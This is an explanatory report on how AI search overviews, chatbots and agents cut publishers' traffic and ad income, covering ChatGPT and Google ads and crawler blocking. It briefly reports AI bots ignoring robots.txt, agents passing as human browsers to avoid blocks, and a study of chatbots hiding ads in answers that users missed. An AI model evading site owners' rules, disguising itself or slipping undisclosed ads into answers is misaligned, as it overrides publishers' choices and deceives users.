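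TollBit counted one visit by an AI bot for every 50 by people in the second quarter of 2025, up from one for every 200 in the previous quarter. If all those bots had loaded advertisements, *a* would have been about 2% and the price $19.61 instead of $20. Many of the bots load no advertisements, but the count may miss agents that pass for people, and the traffic may have grown over the year or more since then.

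If each visit carried a label showing whether a person or an AI was in control, websites could count the visits made by agents. Digiday reported that browsers sent no such label in 2025. Panigrahi thinks machine visitors should have to identify themselves, perhaps by law.

*Agent-Targeted Cloaking on the Web* (2026) found that about one site in five refuses agents that declare themselves as AI. Most of these refusals appear in no published policy, and they disappear when the same agent claims to be an ordinary browser. Makers who want their agents to work therefore have a reason not to declare them, even though declaring them would let sites sell their human views at full price. That could change if good behaviour earned better access. In October 2026 Cloudflare, whose network sits in front of many websites, began scoring verified bots on whether they obey site rules, according to Rijo's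 *DeepSeek sets a $0.75 web search price as Cloudflare grades bots on conduct* (2026).

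## From lost visits to lost income

Agents still account for few visits to most sites, so the traffic that publishers have lost to language models so far is mainly search traffic. The income they lose depends on how many visits disappear and how much each would have earned.

### One site, two estimates

Take a site that would receive 1,000,000 visits a month from search if Google had no AI Overviews. Each visitor opens one page and the site earns $20 per thousand page views, so search brings in $20,000 a month. Suppose that 42% of these visits come from searches that now show an overview, and that overviews cut the clicks on those searches by 38%, as in Agarwal and Sen's experiment. Then

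lost visits = 1,000,000 × 0.42 × 0.38 ≈ 160,000

lost income = 160,000 × $20 ÷ 1,000 = $3,200

The site loses 16% of its search income. If it lost only 5% of its search visits, as English Wikipedia did in 2024, it would lose 50,000 visits and $1,000.

The larger estimate depends on several assumptions:

- The 42% is a share of searches, and the calculation treats it as a share of clicks. People clicked slightly less on searches that trigger overviews even when the extension hid them, so the share of clicks is nearer 40% and the loss nearer $3,050.
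- Visitors open one page each. At 1.5 pages per visit the site would earn $30,000 and lose $4,800, which is still 16%.
- The lost visits would have earned as much as the others. They may have earned less.
- The site's readers search for the same mix of things as the people in the experiment. A site that mostly answers questions would lose more.
- The million visits are what the site would get without overviews. A site that counts a million today has already lost about 190,000 visits, or $3,800 a month.

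The 5% is probably too low for an American site in 2026, because it includes many readers who weren't yet getting overviews.

Wikipedia carries no advertising, but Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan estimate how much income a site with advertising would lose if it lost the same visits. They assume that each page has 5.22 advertising spaces, that advertisers fill 75–90% of them and pay $3.28 to $9.37 per thousand ad impressions (CPM), and that the publisher keeps 70% of the money. The publisher would then earn $8.99 to $30.81 per thousand page views. At one page view per visit, losing 100 million visits a month would cost it $0.9 million to $3.1 million a month.

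That estimate leaves out the articles people would have opened next. About 40% of Wikipedia's traffic comes from clicks between its own articles, so each visit from outside leads to about 1.67 page views on average. If search visitors are typical, the loss would be $1.5 million to $5.2 million a month.

### Traffic and revenue in company accounts

Four American companies gave figures for both traffic and advertising revenue in the third quarter of 2026. Rijo (2026), in *Ziff Davis loses 37% of Google traffic*, covers Ziff Davis, which owns CNET, IGN and PCMag, and USA TODAY Co., the newspaper group once called Gannett. People Inc., the owner of Allrecipes and Investopedia, is the subject of Rijo's *People Inc. loses 26% of core web sessions* (2026), and Reddit of Rijo's *Reddit ad revenue gains 54% to $847m* (2026). Changes are from a year earlier:

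| Company | Traffic | Advertising revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Ziff Davis | Visits from Google's unpaid results: down about 37% | Advertising and performance marketing: down 7.7% |
| People Inc. | Visits to its 19 main sites: down 26% | Digital advertising: down 8% |
| USA TODAY Co. | Monthly unique visitors: down 14% | Automated and recommendation advertising: down 32% |
| Reddit | Daily users: stalled at 130.3 million | All advertising: up 54% |

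At Ziff Davis and People Inc., advertising revenue fell much less than traffic. For Ziff Davis, this is partly because Google is only one of its sources of visitors. Search visitors may also be worth less than others. Mike Reed, USA TODAY Co.'s chief executive, calls them the lowest-value users by CPM. As with ad blocking, a company that sells some of its advertising directly at first loses mostly cheap automated advertising when traffic falls.

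The USA TODAY Co. figure fits this explanation because it covers only the advertising that depends on visitors from search, which is often the only kind small sites have. But the company also blamed the loss of an advertising partner and a new Google policy against sites that interfere with the browser's back button, so AI did not cause the whole 32% fall.

Ziff Davis had already lost about 23% of its Google visits a year earlier, so it now gets roughly half as many as it did two years ago. Its chief executive, Vivek Shah, told analysts that "we're not planning on a search recovery". He also said the company's pages had appeared about 2.7 billion times in AI Overviews and AI Mode, almost ten times the number of clicks it received from Google Search. Most appearances in ordinary search results don't lead to a click either, so the comparison is less bad than it sounds.

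People Inc.'s digital revenue rose 2% despite the fall in advertising, because other companies paid 49% more to use its articles. Reddit's advertising is growing quickly, but lost visits may hurt it too. Its search referrals fell by more than a million a week in October, and the daily audience it sells to advertisers could shrink by more than a tenth in the fourth quarter.

### What other publishers report

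Most publishers' reports cover only traffic. DMG Media, which owns the *Daily Mail* and *Metro*, told the UK Competition and Markets Authority that AI Overviews had cut its click-through rates by as much as 89% in 2025 (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *Publishers report traffic losses as Google expands AI search*). A click-through rate is the share of a link's appearances in search results that lead to a click. The 89% figure is DMG's worst case, and DMG chose it for a regulator that could restrict Google, so it is weak evidence of how much the company's total traffic fell.

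According to Digiday, the PPA, which represents British magazine publishers, gave evidence that many brands had reported click-through rates falling by 10–25% in a year even where their search rankings were stable. One lifestyle site's article on getting rid of a particular insect still ranked on the first page of results and appeared about as often as before, but its click-through rate fell from 5.1% to 0.6%. The article may have slipped several places within the first page, though, which could explain some of the fall.

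Digital Content Next, an American trade body for publishers, collected figures from 19 members for May and June 2025. All of them had lost between 1% and 25% of their Google traffic. The median loss was 10%, with news brands losing 7% and other brands 14%, according to Stacked Marketer's *Does AI hurt search traffic… or not?*. These losses are much closer to the 16% in the worked example than to DMG's 89%.

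One exception is the French newspaper *Le Monde*, which says its audience hasn't dropped since Google launched AI Overviews in France (Southern, 2026). It has been gaining subscribers, and some of its readers use its app, so its search visits could have fallen even though its total audience held steady. That would still be good news for the newspaper, because it can earn money from those readers without Google's help.

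The broadest figures come from Chartbeat, which measures audiences for publishers. Google search referrals to more than 2,500 publisher sites fell by a third in the year to November 2025 (Tobitt, *Global publisher Google traffic dropped by a third in 2025*, 2026). In another Chartbeat comparison, covering hundreds of publishers, they fell 40% between July 2025 and July 2026, twice the previous year's decline (Abu-Fadel, *Publishers test AI search strategies as Google referrals fall 40%*). According to the University of Oxford, media leaders surveyed for a report published in January 2026 expected search referrals to fall 43% over the next three years. The recent decline has been much faster, although part of it came before the survey.

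### Other reasons for the decline

Falls of 33% or 40% are much larger than the 15–20% fall that the overview experiment would predict across all searches, and publishers' traffic has also been falling for other reasons.

Some losses began before overviews existed. *The Wall Street Journal*, as quoted by the Dreier Roundtable, reported that *Business Insider*'s search traffic fell 55% between April 2022 and April 2025. Overviews did not exist for the first two of those three years. Articles about the damage AI has done still cite the figure, partly because *Business Insider* cut about 21% of its staff soon afterwards.

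Big American news sites have also lost visits that didn't come through search. Tobitt (2026), in *Traffic to 10 biggest US news websites down a third*, found that monthly visits to the 50 largest fell from 4.9 billion in July 2024 to 3.1 billion in July 2026. Search visits fell by 42%. Search's average share of the sites' traffic fell from 32% to 30%, which implies that other visits fell by about 35%. An overview can't directly divert a reader who types in a newspaper's address, but people who stop finding a site through search may also stop returning to it.

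Measuring from July 2024 exaggerates the decline, because that month fell in the middle of a presidential campaign. Visits had risen 23% over the previous year, and the decline from July 2023 was a little over a fifth.

In Chartbeat's data, by contrast, overall traffic to North American publishers held steady while search's share of page views fell from 21% to 12% in the year to the third quarter of 2026 (Rijo's *Search drops to 12% of North American publisher pageviews, Chartbeat finds*). If the total was exactly flat, page views from search fell by 43% and all others rose by 11%. Chartbeat counts page views at its own clients, while Tobitt's figures are visits to the largest news websites, so a reader who switches to a newspaper's app appears in them as a lost visitor. Chartbeat's clients may have kept much of their advertising income if the new page views earned as much as the search views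 they replaced.

Readers have changed their habits as well. Tobitt mentions the move towards social media and individual writers, and visits to the newsletter platform Substack rose 179% in three years. *Habitual Publisher Traffic Is Collapsing* (Clarkson-Bennett, 2026) argues that AI isn't the root cause of the decline, because direct visits and searches for publishers by name had been falling for some time. Search Engine Land also cites paywalls. Social networks send fewer readers too, with referrals down 50% from Facebook since 2019 and 65% from X since Elon Musk bought it, according to Chartbeat figures cited by Stacked Marketer.

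Changes in Google's rankings are harder to separate from the effect of overviews, because a publisher sees the same thing in both cases, which is fewer clicks. Figures from Seer Interactive offer a rough way to do it. In Seer Interactive's *Search Engine Land Shares AIO Impact on CTR* (2025), click-through rates fell 61% on searches with overviews and 41% on searches without them. If whatever caused the 41% fall affected both kinds of search equally, overviews account for the rest:

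1 − (0.39 ÷ 0.59) ≈ 0.34

On this assumption, overviews cut clicks by a further 34%, close to the 38% in the experiment. The assumption is strong, since Google chooses which searches get an overview, but two very different methods give similar results. These results also suggest that a publisher who blames overviews for a 60% loss is probably overstating their effect.

### Google's case

When Google first claimed, in August 2025, that total clicks to websites had been "relatively stable," some independent evidence supported the claim. Search Engine Roundtable's *Chartbeat* (2025) described figures in which search supplied a steady share of major news publishers' traffic. Chartbeat's later figures are evidence against Google's claim.

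Google's statement covers all websites and Chartbeat measures publishers, so both could be right if clicks have moved to forums, shops and video sites. But by SparkToro's estimates, clicks per search in America fell so much between 2024 and 2026 that searches would have had to grow by 55% to keep total clicks steady. The overview experiment found no sign that overviews make people search more. Google could settle the question by publishing its click totals.

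Google also says that clicks from overviews are "higher quality", meaning that people stay longer on the sites they open. Helen Havlak, the publisher of the technology site The Verge, says her site's data don't support this, according to Michigan Public's *Online news publishers face 'extinction-level event' from Google's AI-powered search* (2025). The overview experiment didn't support it either. Neither do Chartbeat's figures for all readers, though they are a weaker test. PPC Land reports that the average time readers spent with an article fell by less than a second between two quarters, even as search referrals dropped.

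If overviews remove 38% of clicks, better visits would protect a site's income only if each remaining visit earned 61% more, since 1 ÷ 0.62 is about 1.61. Visitors would have to open more pages or scroll past more advertisements, because reading one page more slowly earns the site little.

The strongest part of Google's argument is that publishers lose little when they lose low-value visitors. Reed's remark about search visitors and the modest fall in advertising revenue at Ziff Davis and People Inc. both support this. The argument is less reassuring for a small site that has only low-value visitors.

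Some publishers are losing visits, although Nick Fox, a senior vice president at Google, told the BBC that "the web is thriving". That is true of parts of the web, such as Reddit and Substack, which are growing. Google has responded to publishers' complaints by putting more links in its generated answers and adding previews of the linked sites, as Hutchinson (2026) describes in *Google looks to ease publisher concerns over the impact of AI Overviews*.

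### Visits from chatbots

Chatbots also send readers to publishers, but very few. Axios' *Small publishers hit hardest by search traffic declines* (2026), which uses Chartbeat's data, reports that page views from ChatGPT referrals more than tripled between December 2024 and December 2025, yet all chatbots together still supplied less than 1% of publishers' referral page views. Among the 50 news sites that Tobitt analysed, generative AI supplied an average of 0.4% of traffic in July 2026. Reuters had the largest share, at 1.7%, and *The New York Times* had 0.2%. These figures may be slightly low, because a site can't always tell that a visitor came from a chatbot's phone app.

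At those averages, search sends about 75 visits for every one from a chatbot. The site in the worked example, with its million search visits, would receive about 13,000 chatbot visits a month and earn $270 from them, compared with the $3,200 it loses to overviews. Chatbot referrals would have to grow about twelvefold to make up that loss, and that growth would probably come with people asking chatbots questions they now type into Google.

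News sites receive the most page views from chatbots but the lowest engagement per article, which Axios takes to mean that people use them to check facts. Sites that offer practical help, such as health advice or gardening tips, tend to get more page views per article.

### Which sites lose most

Smaller publishers have lost a larger share of their search traffic. Over two years, search referrals fell by 60% at publishers with 1,000 to 10,000 page views a day, by 47% at those with up to 100,000, and by 22% at larger ones, according to Axios. The small site from the first section, with 150,000 page views a month, is in the smallest group. If half of its visits came from search and 60% of those disappeared, it would lose $900 of its $3,000 monthly income. Larger publishers are better known, and more of their readers come directly or through newsletters and apps.

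The loss also depends on the subject, since definitions, instructions and recipes are the easiest pages to replace with a summary. People Inc., which publishes much of this material, put the "penetration" of AI Overviews at 82% in its earnings presentation, presumably meaning the share of its searches that show one. In the worked example, raising the share from 42% to 82% increases the loss from $3,200 to about $6,200 a month, or 31% of search income. Product reviews also seem exposed, since they are a large part of what CNET and PCMag publish.

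Travel advice sites may be the hardest hit. Michigan Public reports that The Planet D, a travel blog that relied on its traffic, closed after losing 90% of it following the launch of AI Overviews. This is only one site, and the timing alone doesn't prove that AI Overviews were responsible.

Breaking news is safer, because a model has little to summarise until somebody has reported the story. Digital Content Next's news members lost half as much as its other members. Communities such as Reddit also seem safer, though perhaps less so since AI Mode launched. Publications with subscribers are the best protected from a fall in advertising, but they still need new readers to find them.

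A site's exposure can also change quickly. According to Worth, Shah told investors in May 2025 that an overview appeared on only 8% of the thousands of searches Ziff Davis had analysed. By the third quarter of 2026, the company had lost more than a third of its remaining Google visits.

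## Where the advertising money goes instead

Publishers are losing advertising income, but advertisers are not spending less. US internet advertising grew by 13.9% in 2025. Google's advertising revenue rose 10.5% in the third quarter of 2026, to $82 billion (Rijo, 2026, *Google's ad growth slows to 10.5%*). A company that can no longer reach people on a recipe site will probably buy their attention somewhere else, and the obvious seller is whoever now answers their questions. In search, according to Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan, when an overview answers a question on the results page, Google keeps the person's attention and can sell it, while the publisher loses the visit.

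Some lost advertising impressions are not replaced by advertisements beside chatbot answers. Many questions have nothing to do with buying, and companies keep advertisements away from some subjects. A health site can lose a page view with four advertisements to a chatbot answer with none. The advertisers still have that money, but they may spend it on Instagram or television instead of with an AI company.

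### Advertisements in Google's answers

Google can place advertisements above, below or within an AI Overview, according to Swipe Insight's *Google releases new Ads in AI Overviews help document* (2025). It began showing them in AI Mode in May 2025. In both places it chooses advertisements partly from the generated text. Google's help page *About ads and AI Overviews* says the system matches advertisements to both the query and the content of the overview. Google gives the example of showing advertisements for pool vacuum cleaners as a useful next step for someone reading an overview. In its AI Mode example, someone who asks how to build a website for a small business gets a step-by-step guide and sees an advertisement for a website builder.

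In ordinary search advertising, a company lists the words it wants to advertise on. That works badly in AI Mode, because queries there are on average three times as long as ordinary ones and few advertisers think to list a long question. Google therefore accepts only campaigns that let its software match ads to searches. Advertisers can use "broad match", in which Google also applies their keywords to searches it considers related, or they can supply no keywords and let Google work from their website or product list. TechWyse's *Google Ads Liaison Ginny Marvin Clarifies AI Max, AI Search Eligibility* (2026) reports that broad match is enough on its own, without Google's newer AI Max tools. The same campaigns also buy space on ordinary results pages, where advertisers mostly pay by the click.

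AI Mode shows fewer advertisements than an ordinary results page, but Google is adding more. In October 2026 it extended them to ten more countries, including India, Canada and Australia, and planned to add Britain, Brazil and Mexico by the end of the year. In the United States it also began putting them, labelled "Sponsored", on answers to follow-up questions. Two weeks later, one AI Mode answer for shoppers contained four sponsored placements (Rijo, 2026, *Google AI Mode gains local retailer ads after Search growth slows*).

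### What Google's accounts show

Google's search revenue is still growing, but more slowly. *Google takes AI Mode ads global as Search growth slows* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) reports growth rates of 19%, 17% and 12% for the first three quarters of 2026. Search advertising brought in $63.3 billion in the second quarter (PPC Land, 2026) and $63.4 billion in the third.

Philipp Schindler, Google's chief business officer, attributed the slowdown to exchange rate changes, cutbacks by some Asian advertisers after a change in EU customs rules, and greater use of AI Mode. *Google Says Lower AI Mode Monetization Weighed On Search Growth* (Southern, 2026) also reports the last of these. Google hasn't said how much each one mattered. Similarweb put AI Mode's share of searches in October at 6.8%, which gives a rough ceiling on its effect. If those searches were of average value and earned nothing, search revenue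 would be about 7% lower than if people had made them on the ordinary page. AI Mode does earn something, so its real effect must be smaller, unless its searches are unusually valuable.

Alphabet, Google's parent company, gives more detail in its quarterly filing, which Rijo (2026), in *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3*, describes. The filing separates Google's own services from its Network, the business that places advertisements on other companies' websites and apps. Changes are from a year earlier:

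| | Quantity | Price | Quantity × price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search and Google's other services | Paid clicks: up 8% | Cost per click: up 4% | Up 12% |
| Network | Impressions: down 14% | Cost per impression: up 14% | Down 2% |

The Google Network sold fewer impressions at a higher price, so its revenue stayed roughly the same. Subtracting search and YouTube's $11.2 billion from Google's total advertising revenue leaves about $7.4 billion for the Network, and AdExchanger put the Network at nearly $7.4 billion a year earlier. This revenue includes the share Google passes on to publishers. Google's search advertising revenue grew by $6.8 billion over the same year, almost as much as the Network's total revenue.

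Publishers on the web probably did worse than the flat total suggests. Within the Network, AdMob, which serves mobile apps, grew, while AdSense, which serves websites and is used by many small sites, shrank. It's unclear from the figures how much of that is due to language models, because people have been moving from websites to apps for years, and Google's rankings and advertising policies change too. The higher price per impression helps the sites that remain, but with 14% fewer impressions it would have to rise by 16% to keep income level.

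### Advertisements in ChatGPT

In January 2026, OpenAI announced plans to show advertisements in ChatGPT, arguing that they would let more people use it without paying or with fewer limits (*Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT*, 2026). It began showing them on February 9 to logged-in American adults on the free version and on Go, an $8-a-month subscription. The more expensive subscriptions carry no advertisements. People on the free version can turn advertisements off if they accept fewer free messages a day, according to OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026).

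Each advertisement in ChatGPT appears below the answer, with the advertiser's name and logo, a headline, a short description, a picture and a link. OpenAI doesn't show ads to anyone it knows or predicts to be under 18, and at launch it kept them out of conversations about health, mental health and politics. *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* (Osmundson, 2026) reports that a purpose-built language model infers what the person wants over several turns of conversation and runs the ad auction. Advertisers can describe the conversations they want their ads to appear in, but can't buy particular keywords. If the user allows it, the system also uses earlier chats.

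OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT*, a help page for advertisers, describes a "relevance-weighted, second-price auction". OpenAI doesn't give the formula there, but the usual version multiplies each bid by a relevance score and charges the winner the lowest bid that would still have won. Suppose one company bids $5 per click with a relevance of 0.4, and another bids $3 with a relevance of 0.8. Their weighted bids are 2.0 and 2.4, so the second company wins and pays 2.0 ÷ 0.8 = $2.50 per click.

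At first, advertisers on ChatGPT could pay only per thousand impressions. In May, OpenAI added payment per click and a tool that lets small businesses buy ads themselves (*New ways to buy ChatGPT ads*, 2026). OpenAI suggests starting with a maximum bid of $3 to $5 a click. At $3 a click, ChatGPT would need about seven clicks per thousand ads shown to earn $20, the amount the example publisher earns from a thousand page views.

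ChatGPT's advertising revenue has grown quickly from nothing. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) put it at a rate of $1 billion a year at the end of August. The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries* later reported that the ads were available in 83 countries and had more than 100,000 advertisers, up from 20,000 in late August. In early December Sarah Friar, OpenAI's finance chief, said the rate had been $2 billion a year before the holiday season and $3 billion after Cyber Monday, according to EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026).

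The last figure follows one of the busiest shopping days of the year, so revenue may not stay that high. The total for 2026 will fall well short of the $2.5 billion that OpenAI forecast in April, according to The Daily Upside. Even at an annual rate of $1 billion from February to August, $2 billion from September to November and $3 billion in December, revenue would total about $1.3 billion. At the end of August, MediaPost's *ChatGPT Ads Reaches $1B* (2026) noted that advertising agencies had been complaining of poor results from ChatGPT advertisements. OpenAI cites one online shop whose sales were three times what it spent, but OpenAI chose that example, so it may not be typical.

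ChatGPT still sells little advertising compared with Google, whose search advertising is bringing in about $250 billion a year, more than 80 times ChatGPT's best annual pace. ChatGPT has over a billion weekly users and earns less than $3 a year per user from advertising, though many of them see no advertisements.

### The other assistants

Microsoft has shown advertisements in its chatbot, now called Copilot, since 2023. The company doesn't list chatbot advertising separately in its results, but Rijo reports that search advertising on Bing grew by 12% in the third quarter of 2026, the same rate as Google's.

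Since December 2025, Meta has used people's conversations with its assistant, Meta AI, to choose the advertisements they see on Facebook and Instagram in most countries. Someone who asks Meta AI about hiking may then see advertisements for boots on Instagram. Meta can therefore profit from an answer without showing an advertisement beside it.

Perplexity began placing sponsored follow-up questions beside its answers in November 2024. In early 2026 its executives told reporters that they were phasing advertising out because it could make people doubt the answers. Anthropic announced in February 2026 that its assistant, Claude, would stay free of advertising. It argued that people tell an assistant personal things, and that someone who mentions trouble sleeping should get help with the cause from an assistant that isn't looking for something to sell. Anthropic earns its money from subscriptions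 and businesses, so it gives up less by refusing advertising than a company with hundreds of millions of free users would.

### What the publisher receives

A page about green pool water used to earn money by carrying an advertisement for a pool vacuum. Now Google can put the page's advice into an overview and use the overview's text to choose an advertisement for the same vacuum. The publisher's work helps to sell the advertisement in both cases. When the advertisement runs on the page, the publisher gets most of the revenue left after fees. When it runs with the overview, the publisher gets nothing unless the reader clicks through or a contract entitles it to a share. In its announcements about ChatGPT advertising, OpenAI does not promise a share to the sites behind the answers.

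Agarwal and Sen's experiment allows an estimate of the share of Google's advertising revenue that would make up for the lost visits. People made about 230 fewer visits to outside sites per thousand searches that showed an overview. At one page per visit and two cents a page, publishers together lose $4.60. The same thousand searches produced about 20 clicks on advertisements, roughly as many as when the extension hid the overviews. If each click cost the advertiser $2, Google earned $40, and 12% of that would cover the publishers' loss. At 50 cents a click, it would take 46%. The price per click is a guess, and clicks on advertisements beside factual questions may well be cheap, but at many plausible prices Google could afford to cover the loss.

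Dividing the money fairly would be harder. Most pages that an overview cites aren't on the first page of ordinary search results, so a scheme that paid the cited pages would miss many of the sites that lost visits, including some at the top of those results.

A few AI companies have promised to share revenue with publishers. In 2024 Perplexity offered them part of the revenue from advertisements beside answers that cited them, but such an offer is worth little once the advertisements are gone. It later set aside subscription money for publishers instead. ProRata, a start-up that runs an answer engine called Gist, promised publishers half of its revenue, but Gist is small, so this is a small sum. Google and OpenAI, which have the advertising revenue, have not adopted a comparable scheme for the web at large. Most of the money that AI companies pay publishers comes from licensing contracts.

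### An ad blocker with something to sell

An assistant that answers from a web page removes the page's advertisements, and if it carries advertising, it then shows its own. Unlike the maker of an ordinary ad blocker, the maker of such an assistant can earn more when the user buys something. Google's founders, Sergey Brin and Larry Page, described a similar problem in a 1998 academic paper, warning that search engines funded by advertising would be biased towards advertisers.

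OpenAI promises that advertisements don't influence ChatGPT's answers, that it keeps the two visually separate, and that it doesn't optimise for time spent in the product. It also says advertisers can't see people's conversations. These promises are meaningful, but outsiders can't easily check whether advertisements influence the answers. One test would be to ask the free and more expensive versions the same shopping questions and compare their recommendations, though the versions may run different models.

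When advertisers pay by impression, the company earns the same amount whatever the answer says. By late August, though, most ChatGPT campaigns paid by the click or aimed for a result such as a purchase, which makes the conflict sharper. An answer that tells the reader to buy a vacuum is then worth more to the company than one that says a brush will do. Even if the company never sells recommendations, it may end up with a model that recommends more purchases if it chooses between versions partly by how much revenue each produces.

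People may not notice advertisements inside a chatbot's answers. In 2024 Tang, Sun and colleagues at the University of Michigan built a chatbot that worked personalised advertisements into its answers, and tested it on 179 people. Participants had trouble spotting the advertisements and even preferred answers that contained hidden ones. OpenAI says it doesn't put advertising inside the text, but a less careful company could do so without many users noticing.

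Labelled advertisements are a milder case. OpenAI reported in March that they had no effect on its measures of consumer trust, but it didn't publish the measures. Google says people using AI Mode click sponsored items in product lists about as often as unpaid ones. That could mean the advertisements are relevant, or that shoppers pay little attention to the label.

### Advertising to people or to their agents

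Most of the money so far is going into advertising meant for people to see. Axios (2026) reports a forecast by WPP Media, part of a large advertising group, that advertising in generative AI will reach $100 billion worldwide by 2030, with much of it going to OpenAI and Google. On this view, the web's advertising moves to a few services that still have people's attention, and other sites get what those services choose to send them.

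Agents may instead do more of the choosing, with sellers addressing their offers to software. *Time*'s advertisements for agents are an early attempt at this, and Google plans to bring agents to Search and earn money from them later, according to *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* (Rijo, 2026). According to Stratechery, advertising doesn't work on agents, so publishers would need a different source of income. It proposes that AI companies run an auction that pays sources according to how often answers cite them. Payment would be in stablecoins, which are digital currencies tied to the dollar that can move very small sums cheaply.

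That would pay for usefulness instead of attention, which is appealing, but the AI company would decide both which sources to cite and how much to pay them. It could cut its bill by citing fewer sources, and sites would have reason to write for the citation system, much as they now write for Google's rankings. Stratechery itself calls the outcome possible, not probable. The hotel tests suggest that ads can still influence agents, since the agents often booked through a banner that matched the request.

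Advertising to agents is still a small market. More than 100,000 companies advertise to people in ChatGPT, while *Time* launched its advertisements for agents with two named buyers. If agents compare prices and ignore slogans, sellers would have to compete on price and terms, and a publisher that only describes products would have no obvious part in the sale.

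## Shutting out machine readers

A publisher that earns nothing when a machine reads its pages can try to keep machines out. It can ask their operators to keep them away, have a network company block them, or put its pages behind a login or a paywall. Stronger barriers stop more machines but also hinder more human readers.

### Robots.txt

The weakest barrier is robots.txt, a file in which a site names crawlers and the pages they may not fetch. Websites have used such files since 1994, according to *AI Bots and Robots.txt* (Calvano, 2025). A site that doesn't want OpenAI to train models on its articles adds one line naming GPTBot and another disallowing every page. Readers never notice the file, but it can't stop a crawler, because the crawler's operator decides whether to obey it.

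More sites are using robots.txt to disallow AI crawlers. On November 30, 2026, 959 of the 4,468 robots.txt files in a Cloudflare scan (21.5%) disallowed GPTBot, up from 12.8% eight weeks earlier, according to SEOmator's *Monthly AI Crawler Report* (2026). Cloudflare now writes these rules for many of its customers, which may explain part of the increase.

Compliance with robots.txt is patchy. TollBit's *State of the AI Bots* (2025) found that 3.3% of AI bots' requests went against robots.txt in the last quarter of 2024 and 13.3% in the second quarter of 2025. For the first half of 2026, TollBit looked only at programs that fetch a page to answer a live question. About 15% of those it identified on European sites reached pages that the sites had disallowed, PPC Land (2026) reports. Because this figure covers a narrower group, it doesn't show whether compliance has worsened since 2025. Of the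 European sites whose robots.txt named ChatGPT-User, almost half found it fetching forbidden pages anyway, and the same was true of Bytespider and Youbot. TollBit has a commercial interest in reporting high figures.

A bot can also appear to follow sites' rules because few sites have a rule for it. Only 9% of European sites disallow Claude-User, which fetches pages for Anthropic's assistant, compared with 26% of North American sites.

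Some operators don't accept that they are breaking a rule. OpenAI says robots.txt may not apply to ChatGPT-User because a person asked for the page, and Perplexity and Google take the same view of their own fetchers. Anthropic says all three of its bots follow robots.txt. The argument for an exemption is that ordinary browsers have never had to check robots.txt, and a program fetching one page for one person does the same job. The argument against is that a person using a browser sees the page and its advertisements, while someone reading a chatbot's answer may not.

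OpenAI says that a site that disallows OAI-SearchBot will not appear in ChatGPT's search answers. A site that disallows both OAI-SearchBot and ChatGPT-User therefore gives up its place in those answers, but ChatGPT may still fetch its pages.

### Preferences about use

A traditional robots.txt rule covers whether a crawler may fetch a page, but not how the text is used afterwards. In September 2025, Cloudflare (2025) added "content signals" to the file, which let a site allow or refuse the use of its text for search, as input to AI answers, and for training. *Your site, your rules* (Lee and Becker) describes a fourth signal, which Cloudflare began testing in July 2026. The signal's strictest value lets a bot interact with the page but store nothing. The middle value, "reference", allows indexing, short extracts and a link back, which is roughly what search engines did before they wrote answers.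 The loosest allows summaries and full reproduction.

Licence terms work in much the same way. The site sets conditions for machines that read its pages and relies on the operators to comply. Both can stop a company that wants to behave well or fears a lawsuit, since stated preferences may have legal force, but they don't stop other companies. Several publishers have told Digiday that robots.txt is "unfit for purpose", and many of them welcomed the new signals but didn't expect them to be enforceable.

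Some of these files may also not express the site owners' own preferences. More than 3.8 million domains used Cloudflare's managed robots.txt in September 2025, and in July 2026 the company added "reference" to the file of every customer using the service. An AI company could reasonably argue that many of those site owners never chose to add it.

### Blocking in the network

Cloudflare can refuse a crawler before it reaches a site, whether or not the crawler's operator respects the requests in the site's robots.txt file, because visitors to over 20% of web domains pass through its network first. It introduced a one-click block for AI crawlers in July 2024 and made blocking the default for new sites a year later.

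In July 2026 Cloudflare replaced the single block with separate controls for search crawlers, training crawlers and agents. It also announced that from September 15, new sites would block training crawlers and agents on pages with advertisements unless the owner chose otherwise. Lee and Becker reason that an advertisement shows that the owner wanted a person to see the page. According to Search Engine Journal, Cloudflare planned to move existing free customers to the same defaults if they hadn't changed their settings.

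Under Cloudflare's plan, sites that had already refused AI training could have disappeared from Google's results. Google, Apple and Microsoft each use one crawler for both search and training, and Cloudflare intended to judge such crawlers by the strictest rule that applied. Sites that blocked training would therefore have blocked Googlebot too.

Cloudflare gave up that part of the plan. On September 15 it instead introduced a setting called Disallow AI Training, as described by Rijo (2026), in *Cloudflare drops planned Googlebot block for sites refusing AI training*. The choices are now:

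| Setting | Crawlers used only for training | Google's, Apple's and Microsoft's crawlers |
|---|---|---|
| Allow | Admitted | Admitted |
| Disallow AI Training | Blocked | Admitted for search, with a request in robots.txt not to train |
| Block on pages with ads | Blocked on those pages | Blocked on those pages |
| Block | Blocked | Blocked, including for search |

About 17% of Cloudflare's sites had blocked AI training, while under 1% refused search crawlers. Cloudflare moved the existing training blocks to a new, softer setting, so these sites stayed in search. The setting blocks the training crawlers of OpenAI, Anthropic, Amazon and Meta, but relies on promises from Google, Apple and Microsoft. Google and Apple honour requests not to train, but Microsoft's support for the new robots.txt rule is still pending, according to Southern (2026), in *Cloudflare Lets Sites Disallow AI Training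 Without Blocking Googlebot*. Cloudflare expects that support in early 2027.

Sites answered 13.0% of AI bots' requests with a "forbidden" response in November, up from 5.9% in January but down from 17.3% in October, according to SEOmator. These figures only include bots that Cloudflare recognises. The blocking software misses programs that pass for people, and it sometimes mistakes people for programs and shows them a puzzle to solve or an error page.

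### The bind with Google

Very few sites block search crawlers, because they would lose too much by leaving Google. Google also uses the copies that Googlebot makes for search in its AI Overviews. A site can opt out of having its pages used to train Google's Gemini models, but this doesn't keep them out of the overviews. For a long time, a publisher that wanted to avoid overviews had to leave Google Search or stop Google from showing any extract, which reduced its ordinary search result to little more than a title.

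Suppose the example site from the first section, which earns $3,000 a month, gets half its visits from Google. Leaving Google would cost it $1,500 a month. It would not get back the visits it had lost to overviews, because Google can usually write the same overview from another site's page.

*How AI Browsers Sneak Past Blockers and Paywalls* (*Columbia Journalism Review*, 2025) describes this kind of substitution in OpenAI's browser, Atlas. When researchers asked Atlas to summarise an article from the *New York Times*, which is suing OpenAI, it instead summarised related reporting from four other outlets, three of which have licensing agreements with the company. A publisher that blocks AI systems when its competitors don't mostly helps those competitors, unless its reporting is hard to replace.

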